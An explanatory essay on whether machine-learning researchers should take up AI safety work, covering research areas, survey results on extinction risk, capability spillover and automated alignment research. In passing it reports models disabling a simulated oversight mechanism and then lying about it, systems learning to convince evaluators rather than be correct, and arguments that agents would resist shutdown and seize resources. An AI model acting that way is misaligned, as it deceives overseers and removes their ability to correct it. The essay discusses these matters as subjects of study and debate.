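# Should machine-learning researchers work on AI safety, and what keeps them from it

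## What AI safety research is and which researchers could do it

AI safety research is technical work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially capable systems that act against the intentions of their developers or users. Most people with the training to do it seem to approve of it. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. In its latest round, answered in December 2024, 72 percent of respondents wanted more or much more safety research, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in a single year. If those who didn't reply think roughly like the 1,580 whose answers counted, well over ten thousand researchers in machine learning (ML, the building of systems that learn from data) favour more of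 this work. The number who do it full time is probably in the hundreds or low thousands.

### What safety researchers do all day

AI safety researchers mostly write code, run experiments, and argue about whether a result is real, as other ML researchers do, but they differ in what they measure and why.

Interpretability researchers study the inside of a trained model. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and nobody chose what those numbers stand for. A typical task is to feed a language model several thousand true and false sentences, record the numbers in a middle layer, and fit a simple classifier that tells the two sets apart. The harder part is working out whether the classifier has picked up something related to truth or only a difference in how the sentences read, so the researcher tries it on new topics and alters the numbers to see whether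 the model's answers change. This takes linear algebra, a working knowledge of how language models process text, and some skepticism about one's own results. A doctoral student with a few graphics cards and an openly released model can do it.

Another kind of safety research tests models for dangerous abilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether two models could carry out the steps a program would need to copy itself onto new machines. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned review of the evidence, reports that the models did well at obtaining computing power and unevenly at the other steps. Both models are old now, but the work has not changed much. Researchers have to build a sealed-off computer environment, give the model tools, write the scoring script, and get the best performance they can from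 the model, since a low score may only reflect clumsy prompting. This takes software engineering and statistics more than new theory. A newer difficulty is that models sometimes detect that they are being tested. During one such evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model produced reasoning text that mentioned the task might be a test.

Oversight research deals with work that people cannot easily check. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. One response, called scalable oversight, is to use some AI systems to check others. A researcher might plant errors in a long program, train a second model to write criticisms of it, and measure whether human reviewers find more of the errors with the criticisms than without them. This work draws on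 reinforcement learning (training by reward) and on the design of experiments with human subjects, which psychologists often know better than ML researchers.

Robustness research, which studies how a model behaves when someone is trying to break it, would be immediately familiar to an ML researcher from 2015. A researcher might run an automated search for a string of characters that gets the model to comply with a forbidden request when added to it, then retrain the model against that attack and test whether it also withstands attacks not used in the retraining. This work requires skills in optimisation and adversarial machine learning, a subfield that studied how image classifiers can be fooled long before chatbots.

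Alignment training changes the training process so that a model behaves as its developers intend in situations the training did not contain. In a small example from Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. To fix this, a researcher could vary the coin's position during training and measure how much variation it takes before the agent follows the coin. With language models, a researcher could similarly change the examples or the rewards, then test the model on cases unlike any of the training examples. People who have worked on reinforcement learning, or on how models perform on unfamiliar data, already have most of what this work requires.

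These five kinds of work leave out much of the field. *Expert Survey* (2025) divides technical safety and security research into 105 areas under 20 headings. It asked researchers to rate each area for importance and tractability because earlier overviews had described the field without ranking its parts. Without a ranking, newcomers may drift towards whatever the most visible laboratories are doing.

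AI safety experts also disagree about which research directions are most promising. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, found the most enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (working out, piece by piece, what a network computes), tests based only on a model's outputs, and governance research. But Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided". His remark appears in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. The article also reports that Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its own mechanistic interpretability work.

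Specialists in reinforcement learning, language processing and adversarial attacks could do safety research, and so could good engineers with no research specialty. They would mainly lack familiarity with the particular dangers. Outsiders sometimes know more than people already in the field; according to Transformer, language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering methods that language processing already had. For some projects, access to the strongest models is a bigger obstacle. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study those models, though some company employees report having little more access than academics do.

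### The alignment problem and instrumental convergence

The agent that ran past its coin is a small example of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend and not something close to it. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" earned exactly the same score, so the researchers could not have told from the score which of the two the agent had learned. The mismatch can also arise earlier, when the designers reward the wrong thing, as with the systems that learned to convince their evaluators.

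ML researchers disagree about whether such things get worse or better as systems improve, though few would dispute that they happen in small systems. More capable systems understand their instructions better in many ways, but Bengio and colleagues also cite early evidence that these systems are more likely to find and exploit behaviour that the feedback rewards by mistake. They leave open whether current research directions will be enough.

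Instrumental convergence, the more contested of the two ideas, is the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same things as means to those goals, such as staying switched on or gaining resources. For example, a company might give an AI agent the single job of keeping a web shop's delivery times short. The job doesn't mention survival, but the agent can't shorten delivery times if someone has switched it off, so a plan that keeps it running scores better than one that doesn't. A plan with a bigger computing budget may score better still. The same reasoning applies to an agent whose job is to prove theorems.

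The argument holds only if the system plans over a fairly long span, has enough information about its own situation to take shutdown into account, and has nothing in its goal that counts against resisting shutdown. The system doesn't have to fear death. A sceptic can question any of these conditions. Two of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* made a version of this point, saying that only systems with enough agency are worth worrying about and that a language model on its own has no long-term goals.

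Together, these two ideas lead to the field's best-known disaster story. Someone builds a capable agent whose goal is slightly wrong. The agent hides this so that its developers won't modify it, and it takes control because controlling resources helps with nearly any goal. Of the 17 experts interviewed, seven accepted this story to some degree and two rejected it outright. The views of the other eight are unclear from the interviews. The interviewer had chosen only people who already took existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control) at least somewhat seriously. Even in this group, some gave more weight to slower dangers, such as extreme inequality or the decay of human institutions.

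Laboratory evidence supports parts of this account. Bengio and colleagues report that models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. This shows what models can do, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do unprompted, since the instruction contributed to the behavior.

### Capabilities research and AI ethics research

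Capabilities research aims mainly to make AI systems able to do more. It differs from safety research in its aim, but the two often use the same techniques. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* (2018), a blog post that urged ML researchers to take up the subject, lists a paper on training agents from human preferences as one of its model examples. Companies later used the same method to turn raw language models into assistants that customers would pay for. Researchers use the term "capability spillover" for the extent to which safety work also makes AI systems more powerful or speeds their development. Capabilities work can also improve safety. An engineer who gets a model to follow instructions more reliably, purely to sell it, may remove some hazards. Defining safety research by its aim therefore leaves room to argue about individual projects, and lets people who want their work to count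 as safety label it generously.

AI ethics research concerns fairness, accountability, privacy and social harm, and its researchers are largely a different community from those who work on safety. Studying whether a bank's lending model turns down one ethnic group too often is ethics research, while studying whether an agent will switch off its own monitoring is safety research. The division between the fields is not fixed, though. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but Bengio and colleagues dropped these topics from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems.

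*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed ML researchers and described AI safety to them as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at acting as their operators intend. Much ordinary good engineering fits that description, so a researcher could want more AI safety work without having thought about human extinction. This may partly explain why more researchers approve of safety research than do it.

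### A short history

The early writing on AI safety came from outside computer science departments. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. According to Transformer, many of today's prominent safety researchers credit his essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction with bringing them into the field. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, popularised the standard thought experiment in a 2003 paper, in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips converts everything within reach into them.

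ML academics began working on AI safety in earnest in 2016. That year Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, and six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Its running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had penalised it for doing so, or might disable its vision if it was rewarded for seeing no mess. An ML researcher could run experiments on problems like these without having an opinion about superintelligence. The 2018 blog post argued for this approach, at a time when Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, could describe worry about superintelligence among AI scientists as "very much a fringe argument".

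The later careers of the paper's authors show where AI safety research came to be done. Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic, now a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models of its time). Paul Christiano founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Jacob Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley.

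In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. That November, the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, which led to the *International AI Safety Report*. By July 2026, people further down the companies were signing too. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including John Schulman, another of the six authors from 2016, asked the US government to support an international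 effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Signing a statement is a much smaller step than changing one's research topic, and most of the tools the signatories asked for do not exist yet.

Safety research increasingly happens inside AI companies and at non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which can pay more and move faster than universities. Government institutes run evaluations. Universities have fallen behind in resources but still attract recruits. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that the subject is "super, super hot" with students.

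### Whether they should, and what stops them

Whether ML researchers should work on AI safety is a separate question from what keeps them out of it. A gifted researcher in medical imaging might face no obstacle to switching and still be right to stay in her field, while another researcher might have strong reasons to switch but be unable to find a job in safety.

Some researchers doubt that the risk is serious, while others accept the risk but doubt that anything one can study now would reduce it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with basic AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it doesn't show whether these experts would worry more if they read more, or whether they had already met the idea, found it implausible, and seen no reason to read on.

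Other researchers agree that the problem matters but would rather work on something else, because they enjoy their present subject, find the safety questions too vague, or think other people are better suited to the work. They can tell a survey that society should do more without committing themselves to anything. Portfolio mentions a separate study of over 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main worry. As Portfolio points out, a person can think an extreme risk deserves serious attention and still worry more about other problems.

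Some researchers want to work on AI safety but can't. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with safety mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is close to Harvard's, according to Transformer. Those applicants are mostly at the start of their careers, so these figures are weak evidence about established professors who want to move but have laboratories to fund and students halfway through their theses. A better argument about AI risk wouldn't help either group, because both already agree that safety deserves more effort. A survey that asks only about that belief can't distinguish them from colleagues who share it but have no intention of moving.

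## Arguments for and against machine-learning researchers moving into safety

The usual argument for moving into safety research has four premises.

1. Very capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe, perhaps a permanent one, and the chance of this is not negligible.
2. Technical research can lower that chance.
3. So few people do this research that one more makes a noticeable difference.
4. The work mostly needs skills that ML researchers already have.

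The conclusion is that an ML researcher who wants to do a lot of good has a strong reason to move into safety. It doesn't follow that they should, because the premises leave out what they would give up. A firm recommendation would also require that none of the researcher's other options would do more good, and no general argument can settle that.

Many ML researchers dispute the size of the risk from AI. Those who accept it often begin their case for safety work with harm that has already happened. *Position* (2026) warns that governments could use alignment methods for censorship, but it declines to call for an end to alignment research. As reasons to continue, it cites reported suicides linked to badly aligned chatbots and the help that models without safeguards give criminals. It also predicts that the stakes will grow as systems act with less human oversight.

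*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might develop beyond human level, is a good example of neglect. It assumes that the safety problem will be solved well enough, to keep its scope manageable, but concedes that this is "by no means a given". The assumption is reasonable for a report, but if most of a field works on it, other people have to solve the safety problem.

Machine-learning researchers' techniques carry over to safety work better than their habits do. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, while alignment researchers have to show that nobody can make it do certain things. An ML researcher who gets 99.9 percent on a benchmark would normally write it up and move on, but someone making a safety claim would be most interested in the other 0.1 percent.

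### What one more researcher adds

How much one more safety researcher reduces risk depends on how many there already are. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose N researchers together lower the chance of catastrophe by k × ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm and k is one percentage point. Each doubling of the field then lowers the chance by about another 0.7 of a percentage point, whether the field grows from 50 to 100 or from 1,000 to 2,000. One extra researcher lowers it by about k/N, which is 100 in a million in a field of 100 and 5 in a million in a field of 2,000. The larger field as a whole still lowers the chance by about three percentage points more than the smaller one.

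An advocate can reply that 5 in a million is still a lot. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, it comes to 40,000 lives in expectation. But this estimate depends on k, which nobody has measured. If k is a thousand times smaller, the estimate falls to 40 lives, which a good researcher in cancer screening might match.

People and projects also differ. Let f be a researcher's fit, with 1 for someone average in the field. Let p be the chance that an average researcher would otherwise have taken the same post and done the same project. And let h be the risk the project adds through capability spillover, by bringing dangerous systems closer. The net reduction in risk is then

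(f − p) × k/N − (1 − p) × h

| Case | N | f | p | h (per million) | Net risk reduction (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average researcher, small field | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Average researcher, larger field | 2,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Excellent fit | 2,000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Average fit, contested post | 2,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Excellent fit, contested post | 2,000 | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 11 |
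| Weak fit, contested post | 2,000 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average fit, project with spillover | 2,000 | 1 | 0 | 8 | −3 |
| Excellent fit, same project | 2,000 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| Average fit, same project, small field | 100 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 92 |

With no spillover, the answer is negative only when f is below p, meaning the researcher is likely to be keeping out somebody better. Competition for a post weakens the case for an excellent candidate much less than it weakens the case for an average one.

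Spillover is a harder problem. The project with h = 8 does a great deal of good in a field of 100 and some harm in a field of 2,000, and for an average researcher it becomes harmful at 1,250. This happens because the benefit shrinks as the field grows, while the harm is assumed to stay the same. That assumption seems plausible, since spillover adds to a capabilities effort whose size has little to do with the number of safety researchers. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), a mathematical model of a fund for safety research, also includes a critical level of leakage into capabilities that the fund must stay below. In the model, the fund can tolerate more leakage when dangerous deployment is far off, and less when a lot of safety work remains. This result depends on a simplified, short-sighted treatment of safety.

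### Professional responsibility

This arithmetic assumes that people should act according to the difference they personally make. Engineers don't usually think about their duties that way. A structural engineer who approves a bridge without checking the loads is still at fault even if a colleague would have approved it anyway. On this view, people who build AI systems are responsible for how those systems behave, and should give safety some attention even when p is close to 1 and their marginal contribution is close to zero.

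The argument from responsibility applies to the people who build the most capable systems, whether or not they have any talent for safety research. The marginal argument applies instead to whoever would be best at the work, which could include a mathematician who has never trained a model.

It is harder to argue that professional responsibility requires a change of career. A researcher in medical imaging clearly has to check that her classifier works in hospitals whose scans it never saw in training. It's much less clear that she has to study power-seeking agents because other people in her profession build them. An advocate might answer that methods are reused across fields, and that an optimiser she publishes could end up in a frontier model, but thousands of people would share that responsibility, and each one's part looks small. Professions usually handle shared responsibility through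 common rules. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) suggests that technical papers on alignment should routinely include a short assessment of how irresponsible or malicious people could use the method. Such a rule would add a little work for everyone without requiring anyone to change fields.

### Kohli and Christiano on ordinary reliability work

ML researchers who make their systems reliable may already be doing safety work, if safety is part of building anything properly. Wiblin and Harris (2019) make this case in *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, an interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. They wrote that nobody hands the safety of a bridge to a few "bridge not falling down engineers". Kohli, who then led DeepMind's team for safe and robust AI, agreed and told Wiblin that ML in general and the robustness problem "are not different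 from each other".

Kohli's reasoning starts from how developers train ML systems, which is by showing them examples of what they should do. The examples are always an incomplete description, as they were for the agent that ran past its coin. ML researchers call this the question of generalisation and have studied it since the field began. Kohli also rejected the idea that safety detracts from useful work. Someone driving one kilometre will probably arrive without a seatbelt, he said, but the people who finish a drive round the world will be those who wore one. He expected the near-term and long-term problems to be basically similar, with one difference. A developer can describe the wanted behaviour of a narrow system in a narrow language, but nobody knows what language would be adequate for a system that can attempt any task.

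A few weeks later Wiblin put these views to Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, who accepted many of them. Christiano agreed that getting systems to do what people want is closely tied to making them more capable, and he thought people would more likely than not find a good solution. He was also enthusiastic about the methods Kohli's team worked on, such as adversarial testing (a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail) and formal verification (a mathematical proof that the system stays within set limits).

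He disagreed, arguing that it matters which problems a researcher picks. Some work mainly changes when things become possible, while other work changes how development goes. If everyone did one more unit of every kind of AI work, everything would arrive one unit sooner, so by his accounting the average contribution to a better outcome is almost by definition zero. He considered making an average product work better "roughly a wash". He therefore thought people who care about the long run should choose problems that nobody has to solve to sell a product.

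Christiano gave the example of communication. Getting a machine to understand what a person wants is hard, but companies need to solve this problem anyway, because a system that misunderstands its users is worth little. He worried more about a system that understands what people want but isn't trying to help them get it.

This is a claim about replacement, the p in the example, applied to problems instead of jobs. If customers will pay to have a reliability problem solved, someone will probably solve it, and one more researcher only makes that happen sooner. Kohli's view works well where unreliable systems fail visibly and lose money, but less well for failures that are rare or that appear only under conditions no customer has met yet. Kohli himself gave a reason to worry about those failures, since in ordinary software either natural conditions eventually trigger the bug or an adversary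 finds it. Kohli and Christiano would probably have approved of many of the same projects, but they would have given different advice to someone choosing between a safety team and a product team. Christiano has the better argument on that choice, provided the researcher can identify work that the market won't do.

### Capability spillover and safety-washing

Identifying such work is harder than it sounds. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to do so using benchmark data. They collected dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to reduce each model's scores to one capability score. Among the 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in test scores. They then measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks tracked the capability score.

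Scores on two tests that researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so a researcher who raised a model's MT-Bench score could have been doing capabilities research without knowing it.

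Advocates of alignment work already distinguished what a system can do from how easily people can direct it toward a goal. Ren and colleagues dismissed many of the distinctions drawn between alignment and capability as "distinctions without a difference". They added that if dangerous edge cases do persist as models become more capable, current alignment benchmarks don't meaningfully capture them. They concluded that researchers should choose safety goals that are measurably separate from capability, and pointed to robustness methods that had made models harder to attack without making them generally more capable. The models are now old, and researchers would need to measure the correlations again.

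A correlation between safety and capability scores also doesn't show that safety research makes models stronger. Stronger models might score better on a safety test because they make fewer mistakes, even if a researcher working on that test contributes nothing to making models stronger. The value of h depends on whether a particular project speeds up the development of dangerous systems, and comparing 26 finished models can't establish that. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* would nonetheless have its fund pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capability stays below a set level. This filter would be easy to apply but could turn away good work.

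Researchers also disagree about how bad it is to speed things up. Christiano thought that faster progress across the board made little difference in the long run. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to think it does matter, which is that safety researchers learn from the systems they have. If development goes twice as fast, they get half as long with each generation, so they know less by the time any given level of capability arrives. *From AGI to ASI* adds that misalignment may itself hold capabilities back, because nobody can make much use of a system they can't control. If so, the most successful alignment work would also remove a limit on capabilities, and h could be large for exactly the projects that look most useful. That wouldn't make such work a mistake, since the alternative is to rely on systems staying too unruly to use.

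Misuse raises a similar problem. A method that makes a model obey its operator also makes it obey a bad operator. *Misalignment or misuse?* says the size of this effect is an open empirical question and argues that it isn't a sufficient reason to give up on alignment. It recommends looking for methods that prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over a model's behaviour.

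Another complaint, about image, is safety-washing, which the forum post *Beware safety-washing* defines as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that a company puts safety first. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* applies the idea to careers, arguing that a gifted engineer who joins a frontier developer's safety team adds to the company's technical strength, and that the company can point to the team when it argues against stricter legal requirements. A commenter on *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* compares this with biology, where people worried about engineered pandemics don't generally found synthetic virology companies to do containment better than their competitors.

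The comparison is a good one, but it matters more for choosing where to work than for choosing what to work on. A university researcher who publishes a new test for deception gives no company a safety team to show off, though companies can still cite the test. The label "safety-washing" is also easy to apply carelessly. A commenter on *Beware safety-washing* feared it would become a "bludgeon" against anyone with a different view of which safety work is best, and pointed out that outsiders can check a company's carbon emissions far more easily than the quality of its safety research. Someone considering a job at a developer could ask more specific questions, such as whether the safety team has ever delayed a release and whether it may publish results that embarrass the company.

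### Present harms

Some ML researchers accept that AI is dangerous but think the safety field has chosen the wrong dangers. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that the greatest immediate risk may be workers' loss of agency and economic dignity. It lists dangers including automation that outpaces society's ability to adapt, the erosion of creative jobs through the use of copyrighted work, and damage to how people learn. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examines whose harms safety researchers count. It checks, among other things, whether the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten major venues between 2020 and 2025 mention harm to people and whether they name Black communities.

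Those who study future catastrophes usually reply that the stakes are larger and that fewer people work on the problem. The claim about stakes is sound if the risk is real, and hard to assess otherwise. The claim about neglect is weaker than it looks, because someone who works on present harms can reasonably say that their subject is neglected too. Only 1,708 of the papers in *Whose Safety?*, or 2.5 percent, come from venues devoted to ethics and society, though the true share of ethics papers is higher because they also appear at the big ML conferences.

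Another reply is that the two kinds of work overlap. A model that reveals private information today and one that deceives its overseers in ten years both do things their developers tried to train out, and researchers might use similar training methods on both. But alignment research won't prevent job losses, because an aligned system that does exactly what an employer asks could replace more workers than an unreliable one.

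### Policy, a slowdown, or another career

The forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that safety research without regulation can raise the probability of an AI catastrophe, which the field informally calls p(doom). Suppose safety researchers show that an additional safeguard is necessary. If no law requires it, cautious companies adopt it and slow down while reckless ones ignore it. More capable companies attract more investment and can use their own models to speed up their work, so the reckless companies get further ahead and end up with the most advanced systems. The post recommends more spending on lobbying and policy, and suggests that researchers consider switching to policy themselves. It acknowledges that the weakest step in the argument may be the claim that caution slows a company down.

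That step conflicts with the worry about spillover, because a project can hardly both slow down and speed up the companies that adopt it, at least not through the same mechanism. A demanding pre-release test delays a model, and perhaps only careful companies will run it. But every company, including reckless ones, wants a training method that makes a model follow instructions better, which was Kohli's point about seatbelts. So the backfire argument applies mainly to safeguards that slow companies down, while the spillover argument applies mainly to profitable safeguards.

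Technical work depends on someone acting on it. *Against racing to AGI* notes that much of safety research consists of evaluating risks, and an evaluation is of little use to a developer that can't stop whatever the result. Even when a method works, a company's management has to choose it and apply it properly, a point that 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* also makes. But policy also depends on technical work. A law that requires a test is only useful if the test works, and the employees of frontier developers who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for technical tools as well as political ones. For an ML researcher, the choice often depends on whether they would be good at policy. Someone who can explain to a minister what an evaluation does and doesn't show may be more useful in government than in a laboratory, though this is probably not true of someone who hates meetings.

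The same goes for people who are better placed elsewhere. In the example, a researcher of weak fit who takes a contested post does slight harm, even before counting the medical or scientific work they give up. Others can't get a safety post yet, and Wiblin asked Christiano whether they should take an ordinary ML job to build up their skills. Christiano thought this was basically right. He would happily have accepted twice as many people in AI if half of them cared about the long term, even though it would leave less time for safety research. But a plan to switch in five years is easy to postpone, and Wiblin warned that people tend to get stuck in what they're doing and convince themselves that it's useful.

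### AI systems that do safety research

A newer doubt, pressing in 2026, is whether safety research will need many more people at all. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), power seeking and social bias. Five copies worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single graphics processor, checked the scores and tried again. A monitor blocked methods that copied behaviour from a stronger model or used the test data.

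The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety research had up to eight hours each to devise a method for one of seven of these failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting computing time for training, while the people earned $150.

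The comparison in Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* gave the agents an advantage over the people, and the paper declines to treat it as a direct comparison. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, which is most of research, while the agents reported the best of roughly 150 attempts. The scoring added to the people's disadvantage, because an idea scored zero overall if there was even one benchmark it failed to improve. People produced ideas that scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities for only four of the seven failures. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score and the human ideas closed 20 percent, but the human figure is an average over six people. Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20 percent ahead of the best human one.

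A less publicised test by Chen and colleagues may matter more to anyone thinking of entering the field. They ran the agents 30 times starting from a human idea and 30 times without one, and the human ideas made no difference. So on these tasks people added little, even when they supplied the starting idea. But people had written the benchmarks and the literature, and the agents relied heavily on both. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' proposals were variations on one published technique. In a single trial without the survey of earlier research, the agents closed about 21 percent of the gap instead of 29.

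The failures in this study were ones that people had already found, defined and learned to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, considers failures that have not been, focusing on tasks with no clear test of success, where human judgement is unreliable. One such task is deciding what a good score on an honesty test implies about a far more capable model. Another is combining many studies that may all share the same mistake. Researchers train AI agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be those people don't notice. In most sciences later experiments would expose these errors, but in alignment research the later experiment might be the release of a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make most of these judgements in the early stages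 of automation, and later to act more like a funding body that assesses finished work.

Capabilities researchers get the same agents and can use them more easily because their results are easier to score. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that safety may therefore be harder to speed up than capabilities. If so, human work on the parts of safety that agents do badly becomes more valuable as automation spreads. In the example, the agents raise N enormously for problems that have a benchmark but hardly change it for the rest.

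In March, Africa (2026, *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*) expected agents to take over nearly all well-specified technical work within six to twelve months, and he wanted funders to stop paying people to carry out experiments that others had designed. He thought the scarce skills were turning a vague worry into a question that an experiment can answer and deciding which questions matter, and he didn't expect agents to replace people at either within 18 months. He bases much of this on conversations and admits that he has little quantitative evidence on how well agents formulate problems. The runs in which human ideas made no difference are some evidence against his view, but only for problems that someone had already formulated.

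If he is roughly right, the case for moving gets stronger for an experienced ML researcher with good judgement about what is worth testing, and weaker for a newcomer whose main strength is running experiments. This is a difficulty for newcomers, because people usually acquire that judgement by running a lot of experiments.

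## What surveys show about researchers' views of the risk

The case for moving into safety starts from the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe, and several groups have asked researchers how likely that is. Many give a probability high enough to matter, but their estimates vary enormously, and few mention extinction when asked to name their main worry about AI.

### The AI Impacts series

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the longest-running survey series, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first two rounds went to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the leading ML conferences. From 2023 the organisers added four more venues, whose authors had similar opinions. Most of the questions stayed the same, so the rounds can be compared. The 2016 figures below come mainly from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the 2022 and 2023 figures from *Thousands of AI Authors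 on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The 2024 figures, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026, come from Portfolio.

| Round | Replies | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar | Even chance of HLMI by | Even chance of automating all jobs by | Want more safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | – | 2061 | 2136 | 49% |
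| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 | 2164 | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 | 2116 | 70% |
| 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 72% |

In the surveys, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimated when HLMI would be feasible, even if no one used it. The forecast date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in the year ChatGPT appeared, and another five years earlier in the next survey.

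In the most quoted question, respondents estimate how likely progress in AI is to lead to human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of power for humanity. The median answer rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, and the mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3 percent.

The median answer doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinion moved much less. Survey respondents tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when only a few people change their minds. Averaged across the three versions of the question AI Impacts asked, the share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent rose from about 47 percent in 2023 to 51 percent in 2024, which was enough to double the median. The rise could reflect growing concern, but the response rate also fell by a third, so it could partly reflect a change in who answered.

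The latest answers also date from December 2024, before most of the systems now in use existed. The organisers think the sample probably under-represents people at frontier developers, which publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts recruits respondents from. So the surveys mostly reflect the views of the wider research community, many of whose members have never trained a very large model.

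### How much the numbers can bear

Researchers' estimates vary widely around the median of 10 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) points out that the 1,321 researchers who answered the main version in 2023 gave estimates from 0 to 100 percent. In 2024, about a quarter of respondents gave at least 25 percent.

Another question in the series asks respondents to suppose that HLMI will exist and to divide 100 percent among five kinds of long-run outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet 48 percent of those optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome (the question's example was human extinction), a far higher risk than anyone would accept in a new aircraft.

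The wording of a question changes the answers a good deal. One of the three versions of the extinction question asks only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. These are a subset of the catastrophes that AI advances might cause, so the answers should be the same or lower than for the general version. In 2023 they were slightly higher, with 51 percent of respondents giving a probability of at least 10 percent, compared with 47 percent for the general version. The gap is small enough to be chance, since different people answered each version, but there was no sign of the expected drop. Perhaps naming a specific cause makes a catastrophe easier to imagine.

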